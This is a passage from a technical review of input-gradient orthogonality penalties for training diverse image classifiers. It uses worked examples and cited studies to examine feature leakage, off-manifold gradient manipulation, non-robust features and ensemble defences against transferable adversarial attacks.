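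A penalty could bring the cosine between two such networks' gradients down to exactly zero without removing the shared part, by turning the unrelated parts from 90 to about 95 degrees apart. At most 13 exactly orthogonal gradients could each keep a component of 0.27 along the shared direction, because the squared components of one direction along a set of mutually orthogonal directions add up to at most 1. In a larger collection, that proportion would have to fall, but a network could reduce it by lengthening the unrelated part of its gradient while still responding to the shared direction as strongly as before.

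*Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) reports a clear parallel for weights instead of input gradients. It adapted a pretrained network to predict brain activity, using different random seeds. The weight changes from two seeds had a cosine of 0.026, but their effects on the predictions had a correlation of 0.934. The method builds each weight change from a random matrix that barely moves during training, so the changes are nearly orthogonal whatever the networks learn.

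Teney and colleagues trained 32 networks on the collages with different seeds, and all of them relied on the digit. If their gradients were as close to orthogonal as those of Wang and colleagues' networks, the networks would nearly have satisfied a squared-cosine penalty despite sharing a shortcut. On the ionosphere data, a fall in the squared cosine from 1 to 0 shows that the penalty changed the models substantially. On photographs, the penalty may have changed nothing even if the final value is near 0, unless the same networks trained without it have a clearly higher value.

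## What counts as evidence that two models use different features

Two networks can have nearly orthogonal input gradients whether or not they share a feature, so checking the method requires a definition of "different features" that does not depend on gradients.

### A definition based on latent factors

Suppose that a process $G$ produces each image $x$ from several latent factors, such as the shape of an object, its colour and the background:

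$$x = G(z_1, \dots, z_k)$$

The list includes only factors that a person could name and vary separately. A model's reliance on factor $i$ is the average change in its output when $z_i$ takes the value $z_i'$ from another randomly chosen image and the other factors stay the same:

$$R_i(f) = \mathbb{E}\left|f(G(z_1, \dots, z_i', \dots, z_k)) - f(G(z_1, \dots, z_k))\right|$$

Two models use semantically different features if each relies on some factor and no factor has a substantial effect on both. Models can also differ in part, for instance if both rely on shape but only one also relies on colour.

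The factors are usually correlated in the training data because each predicts the label. *Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier* (2022) uses an example in which two factors are independent once the label is known. Among photographs of birds, for instance, knowing the exact shade of the sky would not help predict the exact shape of the bird.

Three weaker claims are easy to confuse with this one:

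- **The models compute different functions.** This requires only one input on which their outputs differ. Networks with different random starts nearly always meet that condition, even if they all rely on the same digit.
- **The models respond to different pixels.** Two patches of the same sky are different pixels but one background. Conversely, the colour and the outline of an object can occupy the same pixels.
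- **The models make different errors.** One model may misread a smudged digit and another a slanted one, although both use the digit. Two models that use different factors may make no errors at all.

A harder case is a pair of models where one reads the left half of a handwritten digit and the other reads the right half. No pixel affects both models, so their gradients are exactly orthogonal at every image. If "which digit it is" counts as one factor, changing a 0 to a 1 changes both halves and both outputs, so the models use the same feature. But a person could also name the two halves as separate factors and vary them independently by pasting together halves of different digits, in which case the models use different features.

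Whether the two models use different features therefore depends on the list of factors, and the right list depends on the purpose. The second model is a useful backup if a sticker might cover the left half of the image. But if the digit itself is a shortcut that will stop predicting the label, both models will fail. Researchers who want to overcome simplicity bias worry about this second case, so they should treat the digit as one factor.

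### Whether large gradients mark the pixels that matter

The argument for orthogonality starts from the premise that an input gradient shows which feature a model uses. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested a version of this premise: that pixels with larger gradient entries matter more to the prediction. Their test, DiffROAR, has four steps:

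1. Train a network and rank the pixels of each image by the size of their gradient entries.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top $k$% of pixels in each image, and another that keeps only the bottom $k$%. Set all other pixels to zero.
3. Train a new network of the same design on each copy and measure its test accuracy.
4. Subtract the accuracy for the bottom pixels from the accuracy for the top pixels.

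A positive score supports the premise. A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest.

Networks with two hidden layers had positive scores on photographs of house numbers, but did no better than a random ranking on images of clothing. ResNets trained on everyday photographs had negative scores whenever $k$ was below about 40%. Three other designs trained on small colour photographs scored roughly −5, 1 and 2 percentage points at $k = 20\%$.

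Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs with small changes chosen to cause errors, gave much better results. With it, the same three designs scored about 15 points, and scores were positive on all four main datasets. Srinivas and Bordt (2023) offer an explanation in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*: robust networks respond less to changes that lead away from the data manifold, the set near which real images lie, so their gradients stay close to it.

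Shah, Jain and Netrapalli point out that DiffROAR cannot work on data where every feature is positive in one class and negative in the other, because any subset of the features predicts the label equally well. This limitation is especially relevant here because Ross's two-input example is such a dataset, and orthogonality penalties are meant for data with several sufficient features. DiffROAR also assumes that the new networks learn the same features as the original one.

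DiffROAR builds on an older test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which removes the top-ranked pixels, trains a new network and measures how far accuracy falls. Later work found problems with ROAR. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) showed that the shape of the removed region can reveal the class. For example, if the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, the new network can use the location of the hole.

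Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the pixel rankings before removing pixels. Blurring cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, probably because it makes the removed pixels clump together. On bird photographs, accuracy was 71% after removing half the pixels at random, but 28% after removing a random rectangle of the same area. Some of the negative DiffROAR scores could therefore reflect how the pixels were arranged, although neither paper tested this.

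Testing without retraining would be worse, because a network may fail on masked images only because it was not trained on any. For this reason, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still counts retraining tests among the more defensible ones.

### Images in which the right answer is known

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli also built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew where the useful information was. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains the same pattern of lines in every image, so it carries no information about the class. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

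Both standard and adversarially trained networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the uninformative block changed almost none of their predictions. The standard networks still had large gradients in both blocks, while the adversarially trained networks had them only around the digit.

In this effect, called feature leakage, a gradient at one image also highlights places where the digit appears in other images. The large gradients in the lower block disappeared when networks were trained on images with the digit always at the top, which supports this explanation. Leftovers from the random starting weights do not explain the effect, since the gradients before and after training had correlations below 0.01 on four image datasets.

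They then proved that leakage occurs in a simplified version of the task. The input consists of $d$ blocks. A signal that identifies the class appears in one of the first $d/2$ blocks, chosen at random, and everything else is weak noise. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, in the limit of infinite width. If gradient descent converges in this setting, it reaches a classifier with the widest possible margin between the classes. At least one such classifier has a gradient with the same nonzero length in each of the first $d/2$ blocks and zero in the rest, whichever block holds the signal.

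With ten single-number blocks and no noise, this classifier predicts from the sign of the sum of the first five inputs. Its gradient gives all five equal weight, although four of them are zero in any one example. The gradient correctly describes how the output would change if a signal appeared in one of the empty positions, but it does not show which position determined the prediction.

Leakage can make two models look more different than they are. In the paper's experiments on this ten-input task, an adversarially trained network concentrated its gradient on the position that held the signal, although the paper's theoretical explanation for that result depends on an unproved conjecture. The cosine between a gradient spread evenly over five positions and one concentrated on a single position is $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45. With 100 positions it would be 0.1, even though both networks classify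 each example from the same signal.

In *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) reproduced the leakage using a different measure, the size of integrated gradients in the uninformative block. Integrated gradients average the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one. They used these because plain gradients can nearly vanish once a network is confident, as *Null importance* (2026) found for correctly classified digits.

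| Training on BlockMNIST | Leakage | Accuracy under the stronger of two attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.66 | 0% |
| Penalty on gradient length | 3.46 | 21% |
| Adversarial, one-step attacks | 3.32 | 0% |
| Adversarial, many-step attacks | 2.31 | 28% |

The penalty on gradient length made the network more robust but hardly reduced leakage, so robustness alone does not make gradients reliable. Many-step adversarial training reduced leakage by only about a third. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026), which shares authors with that paper, again found high leakage (3.60) in a standard network with 99.17% accuracy.

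Plain gradients sometimes highlight the right object. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld put a digit and a geometric shape in the same image, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. In the examples they show, each network's gradient was large around the object it was trained to identify. The same was true of a network trained to classify one photograph in a pair and ignore the other, even though the photographs swapped places at random. Leakage is therefore not universal, but this evidence comes from a few example images, not a measurement over a whole dataset.

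These results are a reason not to assume the premise for ordinary image networks, the kind that researchers usually train with orthogonality penalties. However, none of the experiments used such a penalty, which might make the gradients more or less informative.

### Ranking the measures

The table ranks five ways of comparing two models, from the weakest evidence of semantic difference to the strongest.

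| Measure | What a clear difference would show |
|---|---|
| Cosine between gradients | The outputs respond independently to tiny changes |
| Correlation of errors | The models fail on different inputs |
| Overlap of saliency maps | The models are sensitive to different places |
| Inspection by experts | A person sees two different features |
| Randomising one factor at a time | The models depend on different factors |

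If two models were trained to minimise the cosine between their input gradients, using a low cosine as evidence that they use different features is circular, because it only shows that the optimisation worked. A low cosine on new images shows that the orthogonality carries over to them, but still does not identify which features the models use.

Errors are at least independent of the penalty. Two accurate models will usually both be right, so *Beyond accuracy* (2020) corrects for the agreement expected by chance, using Cohen's kappa:

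$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the fraction of inputs on which the models are both right or both wrong, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the fraction expected if their errors were unrelated. If two models are each 90% accurate and share half their errors, $p_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.90, $p_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.82 and kappa is 0.44.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) notes that kappa is undefined when both models are perfect and cannot be high when their accuracies differ greatly. With accuracies of 99% and 80%, it cannot exceed 0.08, even if the weaker model makes every error the better one makes. A low kappa may therefore reflect a gap in accuracy rather than a difference in features.

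Saliency maps shade each pixel by its estimated importance, often using the gradient, so they can show the same leakage. How much two models' maps overlap also depends on the images. Yona and Greenfeld point out that when a digit is the only thing in an image, even an untrained network's map may highlight it. A network that uses the digit's colour and one that uses its shape could then have almost identical maps, while the two networks that each use a different half of the digit would have maps that never overlap.

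Experts can judge whether a feature means anything to a person, which no formula in this list measures, but they usually have to work from saliency maps. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli cite a study in which people who saw such maps failed to identify defective models and relied mainly on the models' predictions. An expert's impression is therefore best used as a hypothesis to test by changing the image.

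Randomising a factor is the strongest test because it applies the definition directly. It changes the input by realistic, full-size amounts rather than infinitesimal ones, and it needs no gradients. Shah and colleagues tested their digit-and-vehicle networks this way. In a balanced two-class task, a model relies on only one part of the input if its accuracy falls to 50% when that part is randomised and stays the same when everything else is.

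Accuracy can still miss a feature that a model uses, so they also compared the models' raw outputs. Take $f = x_1 + 0.9x_2$, where both inputs are 1 in one class and −1 in the other. Randomising $x_2$ never changes the sign of the output, so accuracy stays at 100% and $x_2$ appears unused, but the size of the output now varies between 0.1 and 1.9. For $g = 0.9x_1 + x_2$, $x_1$ appears unused instead. Judged by accuracy alone, $f$ and $g$ use completely different features, although each uses both inputs almost equally.

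The test also requires researchers to know the factors in advance and be able to change each one separately. Two models might share a factor that nobody listed, and the test would not detect it.

A common test for image classifiers combines the shape of one object, such as a boat, with the texture of another, such as a chair, and counts how often a network chooses each. Standard networks mostly chose the texture, which led many researchers to believe that the networks rely on texture. But *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) argues that the test measures which cue a network favours when the two conflict, not how much it depends on each in ordinary recognition. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also shows examples in which the "texture" contains recognisable shapes, so the test does not cleanly separate the two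 cues.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) instead suppressed one factor at a time. A standard ResNet50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed the texture with a filter, but only 28% when they cut the image into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces. They concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because by their own measures the filter left about half of the texture, while the shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. Their result still shows that the choice of test can reverse the conclusion.

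### What the best model in a collection shows

Researchers who train a collection of models often report only the one that scores best on the test data. This practice, called oracle selection, assumes that users have a perfect way to choose a model. If the best model does well when only one factor predicts the label, at least one model in the collection has learned to use that factor.

Several such scores together can also show that the models differ. Each of the four tests on the collages leaves only one image predictive. If the images' classes are balanced and independent, the tests use the same kinds of input and differ only in which image supplies the correct answer. No single model can then average more than 68.75% across the four tests, the score of a majority vote of the images. Teney and colleagues averaged the best model's score on each test, and the result was above this limit with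 both forms of the penalty, so each collection must have contained at least two models that relied on the images differently.

Those averages do not show how many models differed or whether the penalty caused the difference. The best score also rises with the number of models. If 96 models guess independently on 1,000 test images, the best will typically get about 54% right. A fair comparison would select the best score in the same way from an equally large collection of models trained without the penalty. It would also report every model's score on every factor, to show whether a few models specialize in different factors while many rely on the same shortcut.

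Oracle selection also leaves out how to find the good model. Suppose one model in a collection of 100 is 80% accurate in a new setting and the other 99 guess independently. With 20 labelled examples, the good model is expected to get 16 right, but there is a 44% chance that at least one of the others will also get at least 16 right. With 50 examples, the good model is expected to get 40 right, and the chance that any of the others will get at least that many is about 0.1%.

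## Orthogonal models that use the same feature

Two models can have exactly orthogonal input gradients and still depend on the same latent factor. The earlier example used a curved function that flattened out at the training points, but this can also happen with linear models when several inputs carry the same signal, when the data never vary in some directions, or when patterns too faint to see dominate the gradients. All three conditions are common in photographs.

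### Several inputs with the same signal

Suppose that a signal $s$, such as the brightness of the sky, reaches two neighbouring pixels, and that each pixel adds its own independent noise:

$$x_1 = s + n_1, \qquad x_2 = s + n_2$$

The signal $s$ has variance 1 and each noise term has variance 0.01. One model outputs the first pixel and another outputs the second, so $f = x_1$ and $g = x_2$. Their gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, with a cosine of 0. But both outputs consist almost entirely of $s$. Their covariance is 1 and each has variance 1.01, so their correlation is $1/1.01$, or about 0.99. Replacing $s$ with its value from another image changes both outputs by the same amount, so the models use the same feature.

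The penalty guarantees that $f$ and $g$ respond independently to the noise terms $n_1$ and $n_2$, but that noise makes up only 1% of the variance of each output.

For any two linear models $f = a \cdot x$ and $g = b \cdot x$, the correlation between the outputs is

$$\text{corr}(f, g) = \frac{a^\top S b}{\sqrt{(a^\top S a)(b^\top S b)}}$$

where $S$ is the covariance matrix of the data. In the two-pixel example, $S$ has 1.01 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. If $S$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, the multiple cancels and the formula becomes the cosine.

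No other covariance matrix makes the two agree for every pair of models. If they always agreed, $a^\top S b$ would be zero for every orthogonal pair $a$ and $b$. For two models that each use a different single input, this means the covariance between those inputs must be zero. For the models $x_i + x_j$ and $x_i - x_j$, it means the two inputs must have equal variances. Standardising the inputs, as Ross and colleagues recommend, makes the variances equal but does not change the correlations between pixels.

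Requiring accuracy made the method work in Ross's two-input example, where the points filled two whole quadrants, but it doesn't here, because the points cluster along the diagonal $x_1 = x_2$. The models $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ have orthogonal gradients and uncorrelated outputs, but the second equals $n_1 - n_2$ and contains no signal. If $s$ is the only thing that predicts the label, any two accurate models must both depend on $s$, and they can satisfy the penalty by each using a different pixel.

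Larger groups of pixels make the problem worse. Suppose 200 pixels carry the signal, and $f$ averages 100 of them while $g$ averages the rest. Averaging reduces the noise variance to 0.0001, so the correlation between the outputs rises to 0.9999 while the gradients stay exactly orthogonal. If each model used a different single pixel, 200 models could all use the same signal and still have mutually orthogonal gradients. Teney and colleagues saw such solutions in training, when each new model used another pixel of the same digit.

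### Directions in which the data never vary

If the noise in the two-pixel example shrinks to zero, the pixels become equal, every data point lies on the diagonal, and the two models make identical predictions. Rotating the axes so that the diagonal becomes horizontal gives the simplest example of a data manifold. Every data point now has $x_2 = 0$. For any nonzero number $c$, let

$$f = x_1 + c\,x_2, \qquad g = x_1 - \frac{x_2}{c}$$

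The gradients are $(1, c)$ and $(1, -1/c)$, and their dot product is $1 - 1 = 0$. Both models equal $x_1$ on the data, so no amount of test data from the same source could tell them apart. With $c = 2$, they would give 5 and 2.5 at $(3, 1)$, but the data contains no such point.

With more unused directions, whole collections of identical models can satisfy the penalty. If there are four inputs and only $x_1$ varies, four models can have the gradients

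$$(1, 1, 1, 1), \quad (1, 1, -1, -1), \quad (1, -1, 1, -1), \quad (1, -1, -1, 1)$$

All six pairs are orthogonal and all four models output $x_1$.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) proves that similar freedom exists for curved manifolds and nonlinear classifiers. The title refers to a bank that hides discrimination by changing its classifier's gradients. The bank scores loan applicants by gender and income with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so the gradient shows that gender matters most. It then adds taxes as a third input. If taxes are always 0.4 times income, 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant, and the bank can add any multiple of it to the score without changing a decision. Adding 1,000 times this quantity makes income and taxes appear to matter most.

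The same trick can satisfy an orthogonality penalty. The original gradient is $(0.9, 0.1, 0)$. Adding −20.5 times the zero quantity to the classifier's score changes the gradient to $(0.9, -8.1, 20.5)$, and the dot product of the two gradients is $0.81 - 0.81 = 0$. The two classifiers agree on every applicant's score, and both discriminate by gender.

For the general case, suppose inputs with $D$ entries lie on a manifold with only $d$ dimensions. Anders and colleagues show that for any classifier and any target pattern of gradients, another classifier exists that gives the same outputs everywhere on the manifold and has gradients close to the target. After rescaling the entries, the mean squared difference from the target is at most $d/D$. If photographs with 3,072 inputs varied in only 30 dimensions, this bound would be about 0.01.

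Their construction also shows how to make an orthogonal copy of a model. Split the model's gradient at a data point into a part $t$ along the manifold and a part $n$ at right angles to it. A copy with the same outputs on the manifold must have the same $t$, but its other part can be anything. Choosing $-n\,\|t\|^2/\|n\|^2$ gives the dot product

$$\|t\|^2 - \frac{\|t\|^2}{\|n\|^2}\,\|n\|^2 = 0$$

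This works wherever $n$ is not zero, which only requires the original model to respond to some change that leads off the manifold.

Gradient descent can find solutions like these when the loss rewards them. Anders and colleagues trained image networks with a loss that had one term to keep the outputs close to those of an original network and another to pull the gradients towards a picture of the number 42. The resulting gradient maps scored about 0.8 for similarity to the picture, on a scale where 1 means identical, while accuracy changed by about 0.2%. Training with an orthogonality penalty is similar, since one term rewards correct outputs and the other rewards a change in the gradients. Orthogonality is a much weaker constraint, because it sets one condition for each pair of models at each image, whereas the picture specified a value for every pixel. The experiment shows that such solutions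 are easy to find, but not that penalised models reach them when a second real feature is available.

Some classifiers allow even more freedom, because their gradients can change without changing their predictions, on or off the manifold. A classifier usually computes a score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts these into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that this amount can be any function of the input, so the gradient of a single logit can be anything.

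Take a classifier with two classes and the logits $x_1$ and $-x_1$. Adding $x_2 - x_1$ to both gives $x_2$ and $x_2 - 2x_1$. The difference between the logits is still $2x_1$, so the probabilities stay the same. But the gradient of the first logit changes from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, the direction of $x_2$, which has no effect on the prediction. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows the same effect in an image network. After a change to the logits, maps based on them consistently highlighted the upper left corner of the image, while maps based on the probabilities were unaffected.

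Gradients of the loss or of the probabilities avoid this problem. Kariyappa and Qureshi use loss gradients, as does *TRS*. But loss gradients are not fully reliable either, because a tiny, rapid ripple in the loss, like the one Srinivas and Fleuret add, can change them a lot. A ripple with a height of 0.001 and a frequency of 10,000 radians per unit of input changes the loss by at most 0.001, but it can change the slope by 10.

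In *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, Srinivas describes all this as one problem, in which models make the same predictions but have very different gradients, and recommends training models to be smooth. Smoothness rules out the ripple but not the linear examples, whose gradients are constant. Restricting the penalty to directions in which the data vary addresses the linear examples more directly.

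### Faint patterns that predict the label

Images also contain patterns that help to predict the label but that people do not notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $h$ that turns an input into a number. With labels $y$ of 1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot h(x)] > 0$$

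It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker makes the worst small change $\delta$ to each input:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\, y \cdot h(x + \delta)\right] > 0$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. An adversarial example, an image altered slightly to cause an error, can work by reversing such a feature's correlation with the label.

To test whether real images contain non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues took small colour photographs in ten classes and picked a random class for each one. They altered each photograph slightly until a standard network predicted the random class, then relabelled the photograph as that class. To a person, the new training set looked like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. A new network trained on it still classified 63.3% of unaltered test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

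Some of that accuracy may have come from visible features that the alterations slightly strengthened. In a stricter version, all the photographs from one class received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on visible content would learn the wrong answers. The new network still scored 43.7%, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of the target class.

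*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) disputes that these patterns deserve to be called features. Li and colleagues trained networks on images that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, using one method that relies on labels and three that do not, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. They measured how well a simple classifier could use what each network had learned, as a fraction of the result with the original images. On the small photographs, the lowest fraction across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a particular way of training. On either view, orthogonality penalties are open to the problem, because researchers apply them to classifiers that learn from labels, which can use these patterns.

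A small example shows how faint patterns can hide a shared feature. Let $x_1$ be the strength of a visible shape, which is 1 in one class and −1 in the other. Let $x_2$ and $x_3$ be the strengths of two patterns too faint to see, which are 0.1 in the first class and −0.1 in the second. Consider the models

$$f = x_1 + 5x_2 - 0.1x_3, \qquad g = x_1 - 0.1x_2 + 5x_3$$

The dot product of their gradients is $1 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 0$. Both models output 1.49 for the first class and −1.49 for the second. If an input from the first class is given the second class's shape but keeps its faint patterns, both outputs fall from 1.49 to −0.51 and both predictions change. Reversing either faint pattern alone changes neither prediction. The shape therefore decides what both models predict, but each gradient points mostly along a different faint pattern, because a gradient measures the effect per unit of change,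 regardless of how much an input normally varies.

Ilyas and colleagues analysed a classifier for two classes whose data follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance matrix. They proved that, for a given total variance, the classifier is least vulnerable when this matrix is a multiple of the identity. This is also the condition under which the cosine equals the correlation between outputs. When the variances are unequal, a small step in a low-variance direction can be large compared with how much the data normally vary in that direction. In the two-pixel example, the variance is 2.01 along the diagonal and 0.01 across it.

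### Ensembles that stop attacks from transferring

An attack transfers if an input altered to fool one model also fools another. Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to non-robust features that the models share. They trained five kinds of network on altered and relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. Attacks on the ResNet-50 most often fooled the kinds that learned best from these images.

Security researchers have a good reason to misalign gradients, whatever features the models use. In the example with the shape, the shortest step that fools $f$ has length 0.29 and follows its gradient. Because the gradients are orthogonal, that step leaves the value of $g$ at 1.49. An attacker can still fool both models by moving in the direction halfway between the two gradients, but the step must be $\sqrt{2}$ times as long, or 0.41.

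Kariyappa and Qureshi tested their signed-cosine penalty against an attacker who cannot see the ensemble's weights and so trains a similar ensemble and designs the attack on that. On small colour photographs, ResNets trained without the penalty kept 8.6% accuracy under the most damaging attack, and those trained with it kept 50.0%. The penalty lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 88.9% to 84.0%. When the attacker could change each pixel value three times as much, the penalty raised accuracy only from 3.2% to 11.7%.

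The transfer bound in *TRS*, which depends on both the angle between the gradients and the models' smoothness, shows how much orthogonality contributes. For attacks that aim at a particular wrong label, it is

$$P(\text{transfer}) \le \frac{\xi_f + \xi_g}{\ell_{\min} - \epsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{1 + \cos_{\max}}{2}}\right) - \beta\epsilon^2}$$

as long as the denominator is positive. The numerator adds the two models' average losses on correct labels. In the denominator, $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss that either model gives the attacker's chosen label, $\epsilon$ is the size of the attack, $B$ is the greatest length of a loss gradient, and $\beta$, as before, limits how fast a gradient can change.

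The square root is the cosine of half the angle between the gradients, which is the angle between each gradient and the attacker's halfway direction. It is 1 for aligned gradients and 0.71 for orthogonal ones, so making the gradients orthogonal reduces the whole bracket only from 2 to 1.71. The last term, $\beta\epsilon^2$, accounts for changes in the gradients along the attacker's path. The table shows the bound for illustrative values: losses of 0.05, $\ell_{\min} = 3$, $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $B = 2$.

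| Gradients | Smooth models ($\beta = 0.5$) | Rougher models ($\beta = 3$) |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 11% | 40% |
| Orthogonal | 9% | 18% |

With these values, the bound is lower for smooth models with aligned gradients than for rougher models with orthogonal ones. If $\beta$ is above about 5.2, the theorem gives no limit even for orthogonal gradients. The formula also uses the largest cosine over all possible inputs, and a penalty applied only at the training points does not limit that maximum.

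The training method in *TRS* can't control $\beta$ directly. It searches near each training point for the place where the loss gradients are longest, and penalises their length there as well as the absolute cosine. *TRS* tested ensembles on handwritten digits against an attacker who knows all the weights and takes 50 small steps.

| Training penalty | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Signed cosine, from Kariyappa and Qureshi | 4.1% |
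| Absolute cosine | 0.0% |
| Absolute cosine and gradient length at the training points | 73.4% |
| Absolute cosine and gradient length at the worst nearby points | 93.0% |

Attacks also transferred readily between members of the signed-cosine ensemble. In the paper's tests of the separate terms, smoothness and the cosine were both needed, but smoothness contributed slightly more, so orthogonality accounts for less than half of the method's success.

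In *LOTOS*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024) made networks smoother by limiting how much each layer could amplify a change in its input. This lowers a network's Lipschitz constant, the most that its output can change per unit of change in the input. As they tightened the limit, each network became more robust, but attacks transferred more often between networks. The Lipschitz constant is different from $\beta$, which limits changes in the gradient, but *TRS* penalises gradient length in practice, so its training should lower the Lipschitz constant too.

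Both papers can be right because they define transfer differently. *TRS* counts how often an attack fools both models, while Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues count how often an attack that has fooled one model also fools the other. Suppose 80% of attacks fool one rough model and half of those also fool a second, so 40% fool both. If 20% of attacks fool one smooth model and three quarters of those also fool a second, only 15% fool both. In this example, smoothness makes transfer rarer by the first definition and more common by the second.

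Gradient penalties are still in use. *Two is Better than One* (2025) includes a version of Kariyappa and Qureshi's loss among several options for training an ensemble. Other defences act on the models' internals rather than their gradients. *Learning from Peers* (2025) describes one that makes the models' internal representations less similar, and *LOTOS* makes corresponding layers of different networks respond to different directions.

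### Why less transfer does not show a semantic difference

*DVERGE* (2020) reduces transfer by training the networks in an ensemble to use different non-robust features. Only 3% to 6% of the altered images that fooled one network also fooled another, far fewer than in ensembles trained with Kariyappa and Qureshi's penalty. The method makes the networks use different patterns that people cannot see, but it doesn't require them to use different visible features, so they could all still recognise a bird by its shape, or all by the sky behind it.

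The two-pixel example shows the same thing without faint patterns. The shortest attack on $f = x_1$ changes only the first pixel, so it has no effect on $g = x_2$, although both models use the same signal. For linear models, low transfer of such attacks means only that the gradients are nearly orthogonal, so it adds no evidence about features.

Experiments on handwritten digits show that models using the same visible feature can differ in their vulnerability. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measured how many different altered versions of an image an attacker needs to fool a given share of a group of models. It compared networks that differed only in their starting weights with networks that also differed in design and training. When the changes to each image were small, fooling the more varied group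 took substantially more altered versions. Every image contained only a digit, and both groups averaged at least 98% accuracy on unaltered images, so all the networks must have relied on the digit.

They then took 20 networks from the varied group and trained them further on labels from a single teacher network. After this training, an attacker needed fewer different attacks to fool 85% of them, although each network on its own was about as easy to fool as before. The networks now shared more weaknesses, though their task was still to read digits.

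## Different features whose gradients are not orthogonal

Two models that use different latent factors can have input gradients that point partly the same way. This can happen when a single input depends on more than one factor. An orthogonality penalty then pushes training away from the pair of models that a researcher wants.

### Factors that are independent given the label

In *Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier*, Yilun Xu, Hao He, Tianxiao Shen and Tommi Jaakkola define different features without using gradients. They call two latent factors $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ orthogonal random variables, for an input $X$ with label $Y$, if they meet two conditions:

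1. The factors together determine the input, and the input determines the factors. Formally, $X = f(Z_1, Z_2)$, where $f$ is smooth and has a smooth inverse.
2. The factors are independent once the label is known, written $Z_1 \perp Z_2 \mid Y$.

Their example is the object and the background of a photograph. "Orthogonal" here is a statement about probabilities and involves no angles.

This definition only partly matches what a person would call different features. It excludes shape and background, which anyone can tell apart, because the two are related among photographs labelled "bird", which mostly show ducks on water and sparrows on branches. The definition also accepts factors that nobody would name. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent Gaussian variables with equal variances within each class, then $z_1 + z_2$ and $z_1 - z_2$ also satisfy both conditions. Xu and colleagues acknowledge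 that the factors are not unique. Even so, when two nameable factors meet the conditions, a method for finding different features should accept a pair of models that use one factor each.

### An input that mixes two factors

Their counterexample uses factors with several entries and a curved function. A simplified version needs only one number per factor. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1 equally often, and let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be Gaussian with mean $y$ and variance 1, independent given $y$. The models receive the inputs

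$$x_1 = z_1 - z_2, \qquad x_2 = z_2$$

A model that reads $z_1$ has to compute $x_1 + x_2$, so its gradient is $(1, 1)$. A model that reads $z_2$ computes $x_2$, so its gradient is $(0, 1)$. The squared cosine is 0.5, so the penalty applies to this pair even though the models share no factor.

Suppose the first model reads $z_1$ and a researcher trains a second one with the penalty. These are some of the linear models it could become:

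| Second model | Gradient | Squared cosine with the first | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1 + z_2$ | $(1, 2)$ | 0.9 | 92% |
| $z_2$ | $(0, 1)$ | 0.5 | 84% |
| $3z_2 - z_1$ | $(-1, 2)$ | 0.1 | 74% |
| $2z_2 - z_1$ | $(-1, 1)$ | 0 | 67% |

The only linear model that satisfies the penalty exactly is the last one, which mixes both factors and is much less accurate than a model that uses either factor alone.

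No value of the penalty's weight $\lambda$ makes $z_2$ the best linear model. With no penalty, the best second model is $z_1 + z_2$. As $\lambda$ rises, the best linear model moves down the table but skips $z_2$. $z_2$ could be the best choice only at a weight of about 0.45, but at that weight the models just above and just below it in the table have a lower total loss.

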